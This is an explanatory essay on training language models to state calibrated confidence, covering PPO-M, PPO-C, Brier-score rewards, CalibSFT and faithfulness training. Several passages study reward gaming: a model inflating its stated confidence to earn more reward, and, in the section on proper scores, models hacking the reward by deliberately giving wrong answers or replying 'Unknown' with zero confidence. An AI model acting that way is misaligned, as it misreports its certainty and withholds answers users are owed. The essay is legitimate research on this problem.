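The model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong, as Miao and Ungar write, only in a weak sense. If a barometer hung in a forecaster's office, a visitor with years of records might use it to predict rain better than the forecaster does, but this wouldn't show that the forecaster had read the barometer and lied.

The near-right angle actually counts against the idea that the model shades an honest estimate. A forecaster who shades his beliefs still starts from them, so his announcements mostly rise and fall with what he believes. If a model did the same, its internal estimate should help to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen, the accuracy directions explained at most about 6% of the variation in stated confidence. This looks more like a forecaster who hardly ever glances at the barometer. (The tests could detect only linear relationships, so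 a more complicated connection remains possible.)

The mismatch was also present in a base model, so raters can't have created it, though they might still make it worse. Evidence of intent would have to show that the internal estimate influences the stated number, and that the model departs from that estimate when the audience would prefer a different number. These experiments didn't test for that.

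### Relabeling

The simplest remedy doesn't change the model. A developer collects graded answers, calculates the share that were right at each stated percentage, and shows users that share instead. This works even on a closed model. But it can't distinguish between answers with the same stated percentage, just as relabeling the inflated rain forecasts couldn't distinguish between days with different chances of rain but the same forecast. This limit is more serious for language models because they give so many answers the same percentage.

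A hypothetical model states 95% confidence in each of 1,000 answers. It is right on 95% of the 600 easy questions and 55% of the 400 hard ones.

| What users see | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% on every answer | 0.16 | 0.1915 |
| 79% on every answer (relabeled) | 0 | 0.1659 |
| 95% on easy questions, 55% on hard ones | 0 | 0.1275 |

Relabeling removes all of the calibration error but only two-fifths of the avoidable Brier penalty. It can't reach the last row because it replaces each stated number with one other number, and the easy and hard answers have the same stated number. Separating them requires another source of information, such as token probabilities or an internal probe.

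A real example is the model that Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness, which stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. Relabeling would change every label to 63%, the model's accuracy on familiar questions. On other subjects that label would be about 9 points too high, but still far closer to the model's actual accuracy than 100%.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second language model to predict whether each answer was right. Its ECE was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on others, and its AUC was 0.66 and 0.58, respectively. This restored some of the lost distinction between right and wrong answers, but it required training and running another large model.

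### Two repairs to preference training

Training could instead change what the model says. Any such method can be checked by whether its reward is a proper scoring rule, and the reward in ordinary preference training is not. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues formally that if the reward rises with stated confidence and includes no proper score, a model can earn the most reward by stating a probability above the true one. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how much the text changes but doesn't make the stated probabilities accurate. The argument assumes that reward models give higher scores to high confidence, as they did in the tests by Leng and colleagues.

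Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs that don't need an answer key. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers with random high and low confidence scores attached. For each pair of answers, the training penalty is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\text{chosen, high}) - R(\text{chosen, low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(R(\text{rejected, low}) - R(\text{rejected, high})\big)$$

This teaches the reward model to favor high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

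The second, PPO-C, keeps the old reward model but hides the confidence score from it. If the answer alone earns r̂, the running average of such rewards is r̄, and the stated confidence is s (from 0 to 1), the language model receives

$$\hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

High confidence increases the reward for an above-average answer and reduces it for a below-average one.

Neither reward is a proper score. In PPO-C the added term is linear in s, so it favors extremes. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 1 point above average and a 40% chance of scoring 1 point below. The expected value of the added term is 0.4(s − 0.5), which is 0.04 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The model does best by stating 100% whenever an answer will probably beat the average, and 0% otherwise. PPO-M has a similar flaw, because a well-fitted reward model would favor the high score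 whenever an answer was more likely to be a chosen one than a rejected one. Both methods also depend on which answers raters prefer or the reward model scores highly, and those answers may be wrong.

They still helped. These are averages over six sets of questions for Llama 3 8B, answering without step-by-step reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
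| PPO with rating prompts, old reward | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Both repairs lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. But the AUC was about the same as after ordinary PPO, so the model had mostly learned to state lower confidence, not to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Light training is probably why the stated confidence didn't reach the extremes, and a longer run with PPO-C might do worse.

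### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues built their reward on the Brier score. The model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence q. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the average score for an answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. That score is p², so the answer most likely to be right still scores best. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average and stating 100% scores 0.40. Switching to an answer with a 40% chance of being right scores at most 0.16.

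This reward gives less credit than a plain correctness reward for improvement on hard questions. Raising p from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. In principle, training could therefore fail to improve the model on hard questions, but its overall accuracy hardly fell.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, familiar questions | ECE, familiar questions | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
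| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about paragraphs | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Questions about paragraphs | Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness minus squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | The same, after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

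The stated numbers also became more informative. After training on questions about paragraphs, AUC on other subjects was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the model trained only on correctness.

The warm-up in the last row trained the model to imitate about 500 examples of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, analyzing the uncertainty of a solution. This gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects by 7 points. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

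Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from extra thinking about uncertainty. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 without that analysis. Adding the analysis lowered its ECE to 0.03 but more than doubled the length of its responses.

An error of 0.21 on other subjects is still large. On those subjects, the model sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same question on different attempts, and its confidences in them added up to more than 100%.

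Guo and colleagues used the same reward written differently (2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one) and got a similar result. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%. The model's internal representations changed little, so Guo and colleagues think the training sharpened a signal that was already there, which fits Miao and Ungar's findings.

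Their other method, the marker that a model inserts when its reasoning seems unreliable, has a reward that makes an honest yes/no report worthwhile. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earns −2 without it and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is p, using the marker earns 3.5p on average and omitting it earns 7p − 2. The marker therefore pays whenever p is below about 57%. (This ignores a penalty for using it more than twice.)

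### When a proper score isn't enough

A proper score alone allows confidence reward hacking, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers. Tan and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small models with many different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B.

| Reward | Strictly proper for confidence? | Paragraph questions, easy | Paragraph questions, hard | Advanced mathematics, easy |
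| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | No | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Brier score only | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness plus log score | Yes | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | Yes | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | Yes | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| Brier–log hybrid | Yes | 61% | 19% | 33% |

With the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving right answers. Adding a reward for correctness to the log score wasn't enough to prevent this, because an honest answer then has a negative expected reward when its chance of being right is below about 65%, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence earns about zero. With double the squared error in place of the log score, the threshold was 50%. On the paragraph questions, both rewards reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on the hard questions than on the easy ones.

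By the end of training, some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero to questions they could often have answered. Tan and colleagues counted this reply as wrong, though a user might welcome it on a question the model can't answer.

A sound incentive doesn't guarantee that training will work well. The hybrid reward in the last row satisfies Tan and colleagues' conditions for removing the incentive to give up, but it lowered the score on the easier advanced mathematics problems by 20 points.

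Tan and colleagues also designed proper rewards that penalize overstatement more than understatement, or the reverse. Reporting honest confidence is still the best policy under all of them, but a model that hasn't fully learned its own accuracy will tend to err in the direction that is penalized less, as their trained models mostly did. A developer who wants a cautious model can therefore penalize overconfidence more heavily without rewarding false numbers, whereas a broadcaster who inflates small chances of rain is being cautious by giving false numbers.

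### Escaping a narrow range

Even a good reward can teach a model only about numbers that it sometimes states. Wang and colleagues, who found that small reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 50%, worked out why this habit persists. If the model states the value i with probability πᵢ, and doing so earns uᵢ compared with an average of ū, the push toward stating it more often is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

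If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the average Brier penalty is 0.54 for stating 95% and 0.24 for stating 40%. But if the model states 40% only 1% of the time and 95% otherwise, training pushes it toward 40% about 25 times more weakly than if it used the two numbers equally often.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the squared-error reward, its ECE fell but its AUC didn't rise. The model had shifted its answers among a few common values, which is close to relabeling. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, describes a similar problem. Without a separate first stage of training, the estimates made before reasoning collapsed to a few values and never recovered.

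Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of imitation training before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the attempt's own result (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones, which averages 60% over all 50 attempts, the same as the success rate. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that it gets used to the whole range. It learns reasoning only from the right answers, but learns confidence from both right and wrong ones.

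Using equal numbers changes how often each kind of attempt appears, which weakens the method's theoretical guarantee. Wang and colleagues checked this and found comparable calibration. The table gives their averages for eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets on other subjects.

| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUC, mathematics | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUC, other |
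| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 59% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Squared-error reward only | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then squared-error reward | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The combination was the best calibrated in both groups. CalibSFT alone transferred less well, since it lowered ECE on other subjects but made the confidence scores worse at identifying right answers. When Wang and colleagues tried CalibSFT before five kinds of reinforcement learning, it lowered ECE and raised AUC every time, and accuracy rose by 1 to 1.5 points on average.

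One of the five was DCPO, the method of *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which trains reasoning and confidence with separate signals. According to Tan and colleagues, its penalty is the absolute distance between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and this penalty isn't a proper score. Without CalibSFT, DCPO still did about as well as the squared-error reward, with an ECE of 0.12 on mathematics and 0.32 elsewhere. This is probably because absolute distance pushes forecasts toward 0 or 1 only when the target is a single outcome. If the target is a good estimate of the success rate, the model minimizes the penalty by matching it.

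### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Liu and colleagues aimed for faithful calibration, so their main reward compares the confidence stated in each sentence with the model's consistency across attempts. It also rewards certainty about a mistake the model always repeats, so it isn't a proper score for correctness. Separate rewards for accuracy and for matching confidence to correctness reduce that risk.

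In this method, the model also judges how faithful its own confidence scores are. When a response scores well for faithfulness, training reinforces it more strongly if that judgment was accurate.

After training on 2,000 questions from one set, the models improved on ten sets covering several subjects. Faithfulness, out of 1, rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3 8B. Almost all of this gain remained when the scores were rewritten as hedges. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. The training transferred better than the squared-error reward did, but a model's consistency is probably easier to learn than its correctness, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

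### Would people accept a better-calibrated model?

There is very little direct evidence. Damani, Tan, Wang and their colleagues tested their models on question sets, not with users, and Liu and colleagues' evaluators didn't compare hedged answers with plain ones.

Leng and colleagues tested general conversation on two benchmarks in which a language model grades the replies. On the first, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On the second, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7. PPO-M and PPO-C therefore did little harm, but ordinary prompts don't ask for a confidence score, so the graded replies would seldom have shown what the two methods had changed.

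An experiment with a simpler system suggests that people may barely notice better calibration. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) gave non-experts the predictions of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Calibrating its probabilities wasn't enough to bring people's decisions into line with them, but it helped to then use prospect theory to adjust the calibrated numbers for the way people distort probabilities. Answers to a question about trust didn't depend on the method.

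This result is awkward for anyone who wants calibrated numbers, because they were no longer the most effective ones. A correction that suits the average user will mislead those who take the number at face value, just as exaggerated chances of rain do.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that users prefer more certain responses, but also a study in which medium levels of uncertainty increased trust. Greater trust isn't always good, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may rely too much on a precise number even if it is well calibrated on average.

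### Would later preference training undo the gain?

This also seems untested. None of the experiments above put a model with newly calibrated confidence through another ordinary round of preference training.

Even a slight preference among raters for high confidence could greatly damage calibration. Suppose a calibrated model states 60% confidence in a certain kind of answer nine times out of ten, and 95% the rest of the time. If raters choose the 95% version in 55% of comparisons, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak (β = 0.1), full optimization multiplies the odds of stating 95% by (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4. The model would then state 95% about 45% of the time, up from 10%.

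That happens only if the reward model is given confidence scores, which are rare in ordinary preference data. Preference training might therefore distort stated percentages less than it distorts hedges, which raters see all the time.

Other kinds of later training can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence on common misconceptions before and after models learned a new task by imitation. In one case, standard training worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points, and a gentler method worsened it by 9.1. But those models hadn't first been trained for calibration, and the new training didn't use preferences, so this is only indirect evidence.

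A developer could avoid much of the risk by calibrating the model last. *Know When You're Wrong* supports this order, since training a model to imitate correct labels after reinforcement learning greatly improved its calibration. They could also build calibration into preference training, as PPO-M does. Either way, someone has to keep measuring calibration, because *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging it as long as developers mainly evaluate accuracy. Damani and colleagues have released their models, so an outsider could test directly whether the effect lasts by giving one model a standard round of preference training and repeating the audit.
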